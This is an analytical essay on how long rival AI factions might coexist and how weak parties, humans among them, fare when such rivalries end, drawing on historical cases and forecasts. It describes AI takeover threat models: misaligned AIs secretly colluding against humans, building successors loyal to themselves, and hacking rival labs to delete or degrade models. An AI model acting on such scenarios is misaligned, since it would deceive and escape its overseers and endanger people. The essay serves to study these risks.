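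Economists call companies *superstar firms* when they gain most of a market because customers can easily find and switch to the best product. A slightly better product can then win far more sales. David Autor and colleagues linked such firms to rising concentration across much of the American economy since the 1980s. In AI, a larger share of users may also improve the product. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training those models directly on user feedback.

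Buyers sometimes preserve competition deliberately. IBM did not want to depend on a single supplier for the processors in its personal computers, so Intel licensed its designs to AMD, which is still Intel's main competitor. Humans could try to sustain a second AI faction in the same way, but only while the factions needed something humans could offer in exchange.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

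Courts stop companies from doing many of the things that states do to one another. Competitors can't seize a firm's factories when it is losing customers, or attack it before it has a better product ready.

Competition law also limits how dominant a leading company can become. Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining in the 1880s, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up. But by then, new oil fields had helped competitors reduce its share to roughly two-thirds. This gives some support to the view that dominance declines even without government intervention, though Standard Oil's competitors could count on courts to protect their wells and pipelines while they grew.

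Bankruptcy is also much milder than conquest. General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, and a reorganized company sold shares to the public the next year. Even when a firm closes for good, its engineers can join competitors or start new companies, whereas a defeated AI faction might have no survivors.

A stable group of a few firms is better evidence that leads tend to stop growing than that rivals would leave one another alone. Factions with the same scale economies and sunk costs as an industry, but no common authority, could still be reduced to one survivor.

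### How close the leading developers are

The gaps between AI companies are the best available evidence of how quickly AI capabilities spread, although companies are not AI factions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

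Epoch AI found earlier in 2026 that an 8-point difference corresponded to about four months. By that rough conversion, Anthropic was two or three months ahead of OpenAI and four ahead of Google. Computing power is much more concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

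Another measure of diffusion is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open model's current score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity.

| Source and measure | Date | Lag |
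|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

The table's rows use different tests, so they do not show a steadily widening gap. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. In cybersecurity, the British government's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for earlier models.

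Individual abilities have spread at about the same pace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated software attacks by itself, and restricted access to it. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight Chinese model had strong abilities of the same kind.

The true lags may be longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. A model that is three months behind may also take more or less than three months to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long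 ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's, which depends on future chips and talent.

### Which trends would favor each view

How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks about 21 times as long.

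Waltz's view would gain support if lags shrank at least as fast as doubling times. By Mozilla's figures, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, faster than for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such extrapolations are unreliable. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

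A single winner would become more likely if one developer's lead grew over several generations of models, especially if it used its best models for research without releasing them. Epoch AI thinks AI-run research could widen the gap within a few years, and expects the American lead in data centers to limit how far Chinese developers can catch up in the short run.

The record in AI so far most resembles dominance that rises and then declines. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures a lag for open models that peaked near ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. The top score has also passed from one company to another. But these leads have lasted only months, laws have protected the companies that fell behind, and the companies involved still sell most of what they make to anyone who pays.

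A constant lag would be easy to misread as a constant gap in strength. If open models stayed four months behind while doubling times fell, the leaders would still pull far ahead in strength.

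## How long several rival AI systems could coexist

Forecasts of how long rival AI systems could coexist range from less than two years to indefinitely. They differ mainly over whether the leading system could disable its rivals before they were ready, and whether the rivals might settle with one another instead of fighting.

### Who expects one system and who expects several

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One reason is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international bodies, which technology may continue. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a world order easier to enforce, and an agency that made a breakthrough in AI could use its lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom also thinks support for a singleton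 could grow, because only a single authority may be able to prevent arms races or a wasteful rush to colonize space.

The trend is much the same one that Carneiro extrapolated, and it is weak evidence about great powers for the same reason. Bostrom's hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it has no deadline and does not require conquest. He would count a democratic world republic as a singleton, or a world whose members had all come to share the same basic values. The hypothesis could be right even if several AI systems competed for centuries before agreeing on a common government.

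According to Millidge, a newly created AI could become a singleton only if it improved itself so quickly that its capabilities doubled many times before its rivals caught up. Training a successor now takes three to six months, so an AI with a lead of a few months would complete only a cycle or two. The AI would then have to turn its advantage into control before the next AI finished improving. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long. It could be faster to hack a rival's laboratory and delete its model or plant errors that quietly made it worse.

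Even if no attack succeeded, the leader might outgrow the rest. Millidge draws on strategy games such as Civilization, in which large empires grow faster than small ones. When people play one another, though, they ally against whoever pulls ahead, and the game usually settles into two evenly matched blocs. Millidge thinks a standoff like this among AIs could last indefinitely.

This argument is weaker than the one about training times. In games, players usually know who is ahead and can talk instantly, and Millidge acknowledges that coalitions form more easily there than they did among historical states. AI factions might communicate just as easily but could hide their strength. Millidge also expects AIs to avoid most of the internal conflicts that held human empires back, which would let a leading AI keep growing for longer.

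*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, presents eight scenarios chosen for their potential impact rather than their likelihood. They show how much the number of powers could depend on the cost of AGI. In "Cold War 2," AGI remains expensive, and only the United States and China can keep up with each other. In "The Wild Frontier," it becomes cheap and spreads to companies and criminals as well as states. "The AGI Coup" begins with a race among a few companies, but their AIs coordinate and together become the dominant power, so close competition between developers need not produce rivalry between their AIs.

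### A race between attack and defense

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of an early strike. It has two AIs, a leader and a laggard, which both need the same period of development before they can act on their own. The *lag* is how much later the second one starts. *Attack time* is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. *Defense time* is how long the rival needs to make itself safe. The leader wins if

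attack time < lag + defense time

The length of the development period makes no difference, because both AIs go through it.

Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defense takes 50, and the laggard is 51 days behind the leader. The leader strikes on day 100, one day before the laggard's defense is ready. Now suppose chips are scarcer, so that the attack takes 150 days and the defense 75. The laggard, still 51 days behind, is safe on day 126, 24 days before the leader can strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that limiting AIs' access to resources would help several of them survive.

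In this example, slowing both AIs by just over 2 percent would be enough to save the laggard. Speeding them up has the opposite effect. If both worked twice as fast and the lag stayed at 51 days, the attack would take 50 days and the laggard would need 76. This is a serious problem for the laggard if AIs get faster at planning attacks while the gap between developers still depends on how long it takes to build data centers and train models. With a lag of three months, about the gap between some of the leading companies in late 2026, any attack that took less than three months would succeed, however quick the defense. Scarcity does not help a laggard whose defense takes longer than the attack, because it would lose even without a lag.

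The chance of a single winner depends almost entirely on the model's estimates. For someone who expects the lag to last months but attack and defense to take only days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative probabilities give a chance of at least 92 percent. If the estimates are instead about 30 units of time for an attack, about 3 for a defense and about 15 for the lag, the chance falls to 0.3 percent.

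They tentatively favor estimates closer to the first set, partly because of how hacking works. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, and the attacker needs only one. A defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides devote more resources. Millidge thinks cybersecurity generally favors defenders, but suspects that a far more capable AI would be very good at breaking in.

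In this model, an attack also has to eliminate the rival permanently, which is difficult. Even if the attacker wiped every data center the rival used, the rival could return from a copy on a disconnected disk if somebody was willing to run it.

On the other hand, the model may understate the value of a lead, because in it a completed defense always works, however capable the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which two AIs each need nine months to reach the point where they drive most of their own improvement, and three more to become superintelligent. If the first has a six-month lead, it becomes superintelligent three months before the second reaches even the earlier point. Few defenses that the second AI could have built by then seem likely to hold.

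### When an attack is worth the risk

In the basic model, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI compare the expected value of its options. They argue that the leader would value victory far above peace, and peace somewhat above a failed attack. With invented values of 100 for victory, 60 for peace and 40 for failure, the leader attacks if its chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation reduced the value of failure to 0, the leader would need a chance above 60 percent. If failure were no worse than peace, any chance of success would be enough.

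Trade could make a failed attack worse for the attacker, because it might lose access to goods its rival made. Designers could also make victory less valuable to AIs by giving them goals that are easy to satisfy or that put little weight on the distant future. If victory were worth only 70 in the example, the leader would attack only if its chance of winning was above two in three. But designers couldn't rely on this with misaligned AIs, which would not have the goals they intended.

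The laggard could also attack, but it would win only if its attack time plus the lag was shorter than the leader's defense time, and the leader might strike first. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead or behind therefore has more reason to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their positions and one another's capabilities.

Additional rivals make victory harder because the leader has to divide its resources and disable each rival before that rival is ready. If the leader had an independent 80 percent chance against each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four would be 41 percent. But if all four ran similar software, one flaw might disable them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in diverse AIs, though they accept that diversity could make it harder to align them all by the same method.

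All these versions have only one round, and an AI that defends itself successfully in that round is safe forever. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is reasonable if the first encounter is likely to be decisive. But it is a poor assumption for estimating how long several AIs would coexist, because attackers find new methods, newcomers appear, and a faction that has beaten one rival can use the captured chips against another. Suppose several AIs survive the first round, but each year brings a 5 percent chance that one of them finds a way to defeat the rest. Half of such balances would end within 14 years, although all of them would count as lasting in the model.

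### Ending the rivalry by agreement

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining, because the leader could accept the laggard's concessions and attack anyway. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational states may fight because they can't trust each other's promises, or because each has reason to misrepresent its strength. Their advice to keep AIs ignorant of one another's capabilities may discourage attacks when bargaining is impossible, but that ignorance could also prevent a bargain the AIs would otherwise reach.

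Both sides could gain a lot from a deal. Suppose the stronger of two factions has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. It can expect 48 percent of the original total from fighting, and its rival can expect 32 percent. Any division that gives the stronger faction between 48 and 68 percent is better for both than war.

In the darker ending of the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, secretly agree in early 2028 to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 officially serves both countries but actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The AIs' rivalry lasts less than two years and ends without a battle.

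The two sides monitor each other as they replace their systems. *AI 2027* considers one side breaking the deal with 30 percent of the work complete. That side would have to fight the new systems in its own data centers as well as everything on the other side. If each side began with a strength of 100, the one that broke the deal would have 70 against 130. Breaking the deal becomes less attractive as the work proceeds, and neither AI can break it once the successor has replaced both. A merger could therefore solve Fearon's problem of trust better than a treaty between AIs that remained independent.

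Designing the successor is a more serious difficulty, because an AI that understood AI design better than its rival could build a successor that was secretly loyal to itself. The American AI in *AI 2027* is well ahead, so the Chinese one would struggle to notice. It is also unclear why the leader would share power if it could win with few losses. The scenario's explanation is that neither AI wants to fight, which is more convincing if war would be very destructive. Inspection is also risky, because a faction that lets a rival read its code may reveal how to attack it.

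In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario whose creators worked with the team behind *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organization, mixed together so that neither AI can easily betray the other. They later threaten war against a third AI, which is loyal to the United States. The three agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with half going to one of the misaligned AIs and a quarter to each of the other two. The misaligned pair get three-quarters even though they would probably lose a war, because the third AI cares about the destruction a war would cause. Millidge suggests that AIs might divide the universe in proportion to their power on Earth, but in this scenario the split also depends on how ruthless they are.

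The three AIs design another enforcer, also called Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed connections between the remaining chips and search for hidden machines. Data centers then gradually reopen, and the limits on connections are replaced by devices that let auditors check whether servers are training AI. Even after the enforcer takes over, the AIs are not certain that they have built the agreement into its goals. Pavel and colleagues also have doubts about verification. In their scenario "The Corked Bottle," the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AGI, but both evade it because each suspects the other of cheating.

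If the enforcer works, three AIs with different goals continue to exist, but a single agency can hold them all to the agreement. This would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which can contain many independent agents. The rivalry would end without any of the AIs losing, and they would have little reason to compete for human support.

AIs very good at making binding promises might therefore remain rivals for less time than states have. That ability also counts against the indefinite standoff Millidge describes, since AIs that can hold large coalitions together might be able to reach a permanent settlement. But the case for such deals rests on scenarios and reasoning, and nobody has shown that two capable AIs can verify each other's goals.

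### Two ways to convert historical time

The balance among the five main Italian powers lasted forty years after the Peace of Lodi. A balance among AIs might go through the same stages much faster. How much faster depends on whether economic growth or the speed of the rivals' decisions sets the pace.

*AI 2027* puts the doubling time of the modern economy at about twenty years and estimates that an economy of robots directed by superintelligent AI could double in about one. At that ratio, events that would have taken forty years would take two. A deliberate slowdown might not change this much. In a later scenario by the same team, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, yet *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth as "roughly doubling every year," presumably meaning that output doubles.

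But the Italian economy of the fifteenth century took far longer than twenty years to double. Davidson's figures suggest that the world economy grew by roughly 0.3 percent a year a few centuries ago, a rate that would double it in about 231 years. At that rate, the Italian balance lasted only about a sixth of a doubling, which would take about nine weeks in an economy that doubled every year.

Estimates of how long rival AI systems could coexist are different when based on the speed of decisions. In *AI 2027*, an early AI thinks about 50 times as fast as a human, and a later group of AIs lives through the equivalent of a century in six months, or 200 times human speed.

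| What sets the pace | Speed-up | Forty years become |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that do not speed up | None | 40 years |
| Economic doublings, compared with modern growth | 20 times | 2 years |
| Decisions, at the early AI's speed | 50 times | About 10 months |
| Decisions, at the later group's speed | 200 times | About 10 weeks |
| Economic doublings, compared with growth of 0.3 percent | 231 times | About 9 weeks |

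The scenario's figures for AI are guesses, and the true speed-up could be smaller or larger. Millidge notes that some earlier forecasts assumed AI would think at the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens, or fragments of words, a second.

No single row fits everything that ended the Italian balance. France's recovery from the Hundred Years' War was mainly economic and took decades. Ludovico's quarrel with Naples and his bargain with Charles VIII depended on decisions, which AIs could make in days. Lorenzo's death and Charles's youth depended on human lifespans. The nearest equivalent for AIs might be one model replacing another.

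### What would not speed up

AI systems that think faster than people still need chips and electricity, which take time to supply. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed make AI progress only about 50 times faster, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Millidge expects supplies of chips and electricity to keep growing over months and years rather than seconds. Robots might eventually shorten construction, but they would have to be built first.

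If decisions and hacking sped up while construction did not, the AIs could go through many crises in the time it took to build one data center. A faction that lost its hardware in one crisis could not replace it before the next. The balance of power could therefore end quickly even if economic growth remained slow.

Nuclear deterrence might make some rivalries last longer. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast as a human still needs electricity, and it can't repair a destroyed grid at that speed. As long as each side could destroy what the other depends on, a standoff might last for decades, as it did in the Cold War. New weapons could undermine this deterrence. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both build better missile interceptors. Misaligned AIs might also be harder to deter. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the AI advising the United States warns that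 its opponents lack the human fear of retaliation.

A balance that would have lasted forty years among Italian states could therefore last from about nine weeks to forty years among AIs. The shorter figures are more plausible if the AIs could disable one another through software. Two years or more is more plausible if the winner would first have to build more factories and power plants than everyone else. Deterrence could make the balance last close to forty years or longer.

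Distance could make a rivalry last much longer. Light takes about four years to reach the nearest star system and about 25,000 to reach the edge of the galaxy. Millidge thinks war over such distances would mostly favor the defender, so factions that had settled different regions of space could coexist for millions of years. But a leader could claim nearly everything beyond Earth without destroying its rivals if it stopped them from launching spacecraft.

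## What happens to weak parties when the rivalry ends

Humans who relied on a rivalry among AI factions for protection would need another source of it once the rivalry ended, however long it had lasted. A rivalry can end when one side wins, the rivals reach an agreement, or one of them withdraws. Weak parties have experienced all three, with very different results.

### The Great Lakes after France lost

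For about a century, the Algonquian-speaking nations around the Great Lakes lived alongside French traders and soldiers who were too few to rule them. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes the shared customs that developed there because neither side could impose its own. According to Blevins's reading notes on the book, these customs required, among other conditions, weak state authority and a fairly even balance of power.

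British competition strengthened the nations' position. By the early 1750s both empires believed that the allegiance of Ohio Valley villages would decide the contest between them, according to SuperSummary's study guide *The Middle Ground*. A village could get presents and better prices from one empire by threatening to turn to the other.

Britain conquered New France in 1760, and France gave up the region in the 1763 Treaty of Paris. Native nations that had hoped to gain goods from both sides lost a trading partner and an ally, according to Lumen Learning. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back gifts to them because he no longer saw a need to buy their friendship. American Heritage's *Pontiac's War* describes how he ordered a public execution to show that Native people were now subjects under British law.

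In May 1763 the Ottawa leader Pontiac attacked Detroit, and many other nations joined the war. They took every British post they attacked except Detroit, Niagara and Fort Pitt. The Lenape cut off Fort Pitt for months, until a relief force won the battle of Bushy Run that August. The war continued in a stalemate even after that battle, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Lenape Origins of an Independent America* (2020).

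Britain recalled Amherst and resumed the presents. It also forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, although ministers had been considering a boundary before the war began. The nations won these concessions without a French army to help them. They could still make the interior very expensive to hold, and Britain was deep in debt.

Native nations regained a rival to play off against Britain only because the British Empire split when the American colonies rebelled in 1775. Britain wanted Native allies in the war, and after losing, it kept Detroit and other posts on American soil until 1796. In 1791 a Native confederacy killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. But Britain would not risk another war with the United States for its allies. After American troops defeated the confederacy at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the British garrison nearby shut its gates against the retreating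 warriors. The next year the nations gave up most of what is now Ohio.

The Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a new alliance of Native nations and fought beside Britain in the War of 1812, but he died in battle in 1813. British negotiators asked for a Native buffer territory at the peace talks, then dropped the demand. The treaty that ended the war promised to restore the lands and rights the nations had held in 1811, but nobody enforced that promise. Britain and the United States stopped competing seriously for Native allies after 1815, and from 1830 the American government forced many of the remaining nations west of the Mississippi.

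The nations therefore kept some leverage for about fifty years after France's defeat, partly because they could fight and partly because of a division within the British Empire that they could not have planned on.

### The partitions of Poland

Poland lost its independence while its neighbors were still rivals. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottomans, and Austria was alarmed at how much Russia might gain. Frederick II of Prussia pushed for all three powers to take land from Poland instead. In 1772 Poland lost nearly a third of its territory, and none of the three gained enough to frighten the others into war.

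The Poles then did much of what a threatened state should do, allying with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a constitution in 1791 that strengthened their government. Russia invaded the next year to undo the reforms. Prussia refused to help Poland and joined Russia in a second partition in 1793. After a Polish uprising failed, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest of Poland in 1795.

Formal models allow for this outcome, since a party that no coalition needs can be absorbed. The rivals also need to agree only on how to divide the weak party, not on all their disputes.

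An agreement between rivals can save a weak party too. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of its central region because neither wanted a common border there. Siam survived, though it gave up large outlying territories to both empires. Poland also separated Russia from Prussia and Austria, but the three powers partitioned it when they came to value its land more than the separation.

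### How many states have died

Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of when states disappear. Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, which includes long occupations and peaceful mergers as well as annexation.

Knowt's study notes on *State Death in the International System* report that 50 of the 202 states that existed at some time after 1816 died, 35 of them violently. Fazal's later *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) gives a higher share of violent deaths, stating that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945 and that a state disappeared every three years on average.

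Even these figures are too low for the world as a whole. The 2004 study counts only states with at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition, which leaves out much of Asia and Africa before colonial rule. Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025) uses a new data set to correct for this and finds more states in 1825 than there are today. European colonizers then destroyed many of them.

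Fazal's main finding is that *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals, were about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently in any given year, according to the study notes. If other states had a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, 22 percent of them would die within fifty years, compared with 45 percent of buffers. A state's own power and alliances made little difference.

Fazal explains the danger as a commitment problem. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone, but it fears that the other will seize it first, because neither can believably promise not to.

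Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's *When States Die* (2012) finds that states in territorial disputes are also more likely to die. Lemke's *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests both explanations on a wider set of cases, including rebel governments that held territory without recognition. It strongly supports the finding about buffers but not the one about territorial disputes. It also finds that buffers lose wars more often.

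These results count against the idea that a weak party can live safely between rivals. The Great Lakes nations gained from the contest between France and Britain because both powers wanted their help. But a buffer state has something that each rival fears the other will take, so the rivalry puts the buffer in danger.

After 1945, a state's yearly risk of violent death fell by about 94 percent. It stayed low after 1991, when the United States had no equal, so the end of the Cold War did not lead to a new wave of conquest. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although both countries kept their borders and later regained control of their foreign policy.

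### Africa after the Soviet Union withdrew

During the Cold War, African governments could trade loyalty for money and weapons. Ethiopia received billions of dollars' worth of Soviet arms, and Liberia under Samuel Doe received about $500 million from the United States in the first half of the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1992) traces American support for Doe, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire and Jaafar Numeiri of Sudan to Washington's habit of treating any non-Communist government as part of the free world.

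American aid to Africa peaked in 1985, when the rivalry was intense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Africa* (2005). As the rivalry faded, Washington sharply cut aid to Zaire and Liberia. Its bilateral aid to the region then stayed at or below the 1990 level for most of the 1990s, the same service reported in 2002. Aid to sub-Saharan Africa from all donors fell from more than $17 billion in 1990 to about $13 billion in 2000. Because the population grew by about 30 percent, aid per person fell by roughly two-fifths.

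The end of the rivalry was one cause of the reduction, but the United States was also trying to cut its budget deficit and had begun to pay more attention to human rights. However, another of the service's reports (2005) found that the reduction came almost entirely from security-oriented programs, which suggests that strategy mattered a great deal.

Several client governments soon fell. Rebels killed Doe in 1990, and the rulers of Somalia and Ethiopia fled in 1991. Mobutu lasted until 1997. Their countries survived, probably in part because of the norm against conquest, but Liberia and Somalia suffered long civil wars. The Independent observed that withdrawing support from dictators had not brought democracy and had sometimes brought chaos, as in Angola.

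People are not always worse off when their government falls. Mobutu had kept much of Zaire's wealth for himself, and Ethiopia's long civil war ended when its ruler fled. Humans dealing with AI factions therefore have reason to ask who would receive any concessions, because a faction might buy the support of a few officials or companies and leave everyone else with nothing.

Aid later recovered even though the United States no longer had a rival superpower. American aid to the region grew more than fivefold over two decades, mostly because of health spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Assistance to Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020). Some of it served American interests, such as the campaign against terrorism, but much of it went to treating people with HIV, whom the United States had little strategic reason to help. In 2025 the United States closed the agency that had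 run most of these programs. Goodwill had replaced rivalry as a reason for aid, but it could end too, and a misaligned AI might never have any goodwill toward weaker parties.

### What protected weak parties from a single great power

Some weak parties have survived for a long time beside a power that nobody else in the region could match.

A weak party can keep its autonomy by being useful to the stronger power, but only while that power can't get the same service more easily elsewhere. Britain defeated Nepal in 1816 and took about a third of its land, but left it to govern itself. Nepal then supplied soldiers to the British army and helped put down the Indian rebellion of 1857, after which Britain returned some of the land.

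The Mapuche of southern Chile relied on being hard to conquer. They destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River around 1600, and in 1641 Spain accepted the river as a frontier. They stayed independent for more than two centuries, until Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883 with railways, the telegraph and better rifles.

Legal agreements can protect weak parties after a rivalry ends. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal at the end of 1999. It kept the agreement even though the Soviet Union no longer existed by then and American troops had overthrown Panama's ruler in 1989. Legal protection has also made forming a small state more attractive. In *Membership Has Its Privileges*, Fazal and Griffiths (2014) count an average of 51 independence movements a year after 1945, compared with fewer than nine before. They argue that membership of international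 organizations gives new states some safety from conquest and access to emergency loans.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, survive mainly because nobody powerful wants their land. India could occupy the island in a day, but it forbids outsiders to approach. The islanders would be much less safe if somebody found oil there.

*Resilient Statehood* (2026), a book about eight countries that kept their independence through the age of empires, puts more weight on what weak states do for themselves. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about the book, attributes their survival to diplomacy, timely concessions, national identity and modernization rather than geography. But the book studies only survivors, so it can't show how often the same policies failed. Poland, for example, tried diplomacy and modernization, and its reforms helped provoke the invasion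 of 1792.

Weak parties can also survive by leaving the contest. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) notes that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all stopped competing as great powers and survived. He argues that competition among great powers favors those that act as if they wanted as much influence as possible, even more than their security requires. If the same is true of AI factions, the winner is likely to have expansive goals, and its indifference to humans would do little to protect them.

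### Humans among AI factions

Once one faction had subdued the rest, humans could no longer gain leverage by offering their support to a rival. They might still have some bargaining power if the winner needed them to run power stations and chip factories, or if they could damage these. Like the Great Lakes nations in 1763, they could then make it hard for the winner to benefit from its victory. A faction that won early would therefore have more reason to bargain with humans than one that won after robots had replaced most workers.

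A merger between factions could leave humans in Poland's position even sooner, because it would end the competition for human help without weakening either faction. If one faction withdrew instead, perhaps to seek resources in space, humans would face the one that stayed.

Humans could also resemble a buffer state while the rivalry continued. They own chips and power plants that every faction would want, and each faction might seize this hardware before another could. Humans would be safer if the factions could agree to divide the hardware and leave people in control of some of it, but the factions might have no reason to include them.

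One objection to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's tentative preference for several systems is that leverage only delays the outcome. If one faction eventually wins, humans still face a single system.

The strength of this objection depends on what humans can do with the extra time. Suppose a single winner has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, and the rivalry has a 5 percent chance each year of ending in one winner. Before then, humans might find lasting protection or die in a war between the factions. The other yearly probabilities below are invented.

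| Yearly chance of finding lasting protection | Yearly chance that war kills all humans | Overall chance that humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 36% |
| 2% | 3% | 25% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0% | 3% | 6% |

If humans can't use the time before the rivalry ends, their odds are no better than if a single winner had emerged at the start, and war makes them worse. Even a small chance each year of gaining lasting protection changes the comparison. The years people live through during the delay also have some value in themselves. The calculation assumes that friendly factions are as likely to win as the others, but they might be less likely to win if protecting humans slowed them down.

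### What could outlast the rivalry

A faction that needed human help would give a promise more readily than anything else, but it might not keep its word. Prussia broke its alliance with Poland within three years, and the United States never restored the Native lands it had promised to return in 1814. The United States did keep its promise to Panama, but breaking that one would have angered many other governments and some of its own citizens. An AI that had defeated all its rivals would have little reason to protect its reputation. It might keep its word if it expected to meet other powers later, perhaps in distant parts of space, but that is a weak reason to trust it.

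Humans could try to keep weapons or hardware of their own, so that anyone attacking them would still suffer serious losses. This might work for a while. The Mapuche kept their independence this way until the technology of opponents such as Chile improved, and an AI's technology could improve much faster. A state's people can sometimes wait for a conqueror to weaken. About half of the states destroyed by force after 1816 were later restored. Poland returned in 1918, after 123 years, when all three empires that had divided it collapsed. Humans could benefit from a similar collapse only if they survived the winner's rule.

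Changing what the winner wants would be more durable. While factions still competed for human support, humans could demand that a faction change its goals to include human survival and freedom. A faction that really came to value these things would keep the bargain after winning, since breaking it would defeat one of its own aims. It would also have a reason to preserve that goal in its successors. It might have to give up very little, since it would have the rest of the solar system to use. But an AI that placed no value on humans would have no reason to give up even that much.

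Humans would struggle to check whether the change was real. A rival faction could help, because it could win human support by exposing a false offer. But two factions that had secretly agreed to cooperate could vouch for each other's lies. The terms would also need careful wording, since a faction could meet a goal of keeping humanity alive by keeping a few thousand people in an enclosure.

Humans would have to make such a bargain before anyone could tell which faction would win. A faction far ahead would no longer need the help, and one far behind would promise almost anything but would probably never have to deliver.
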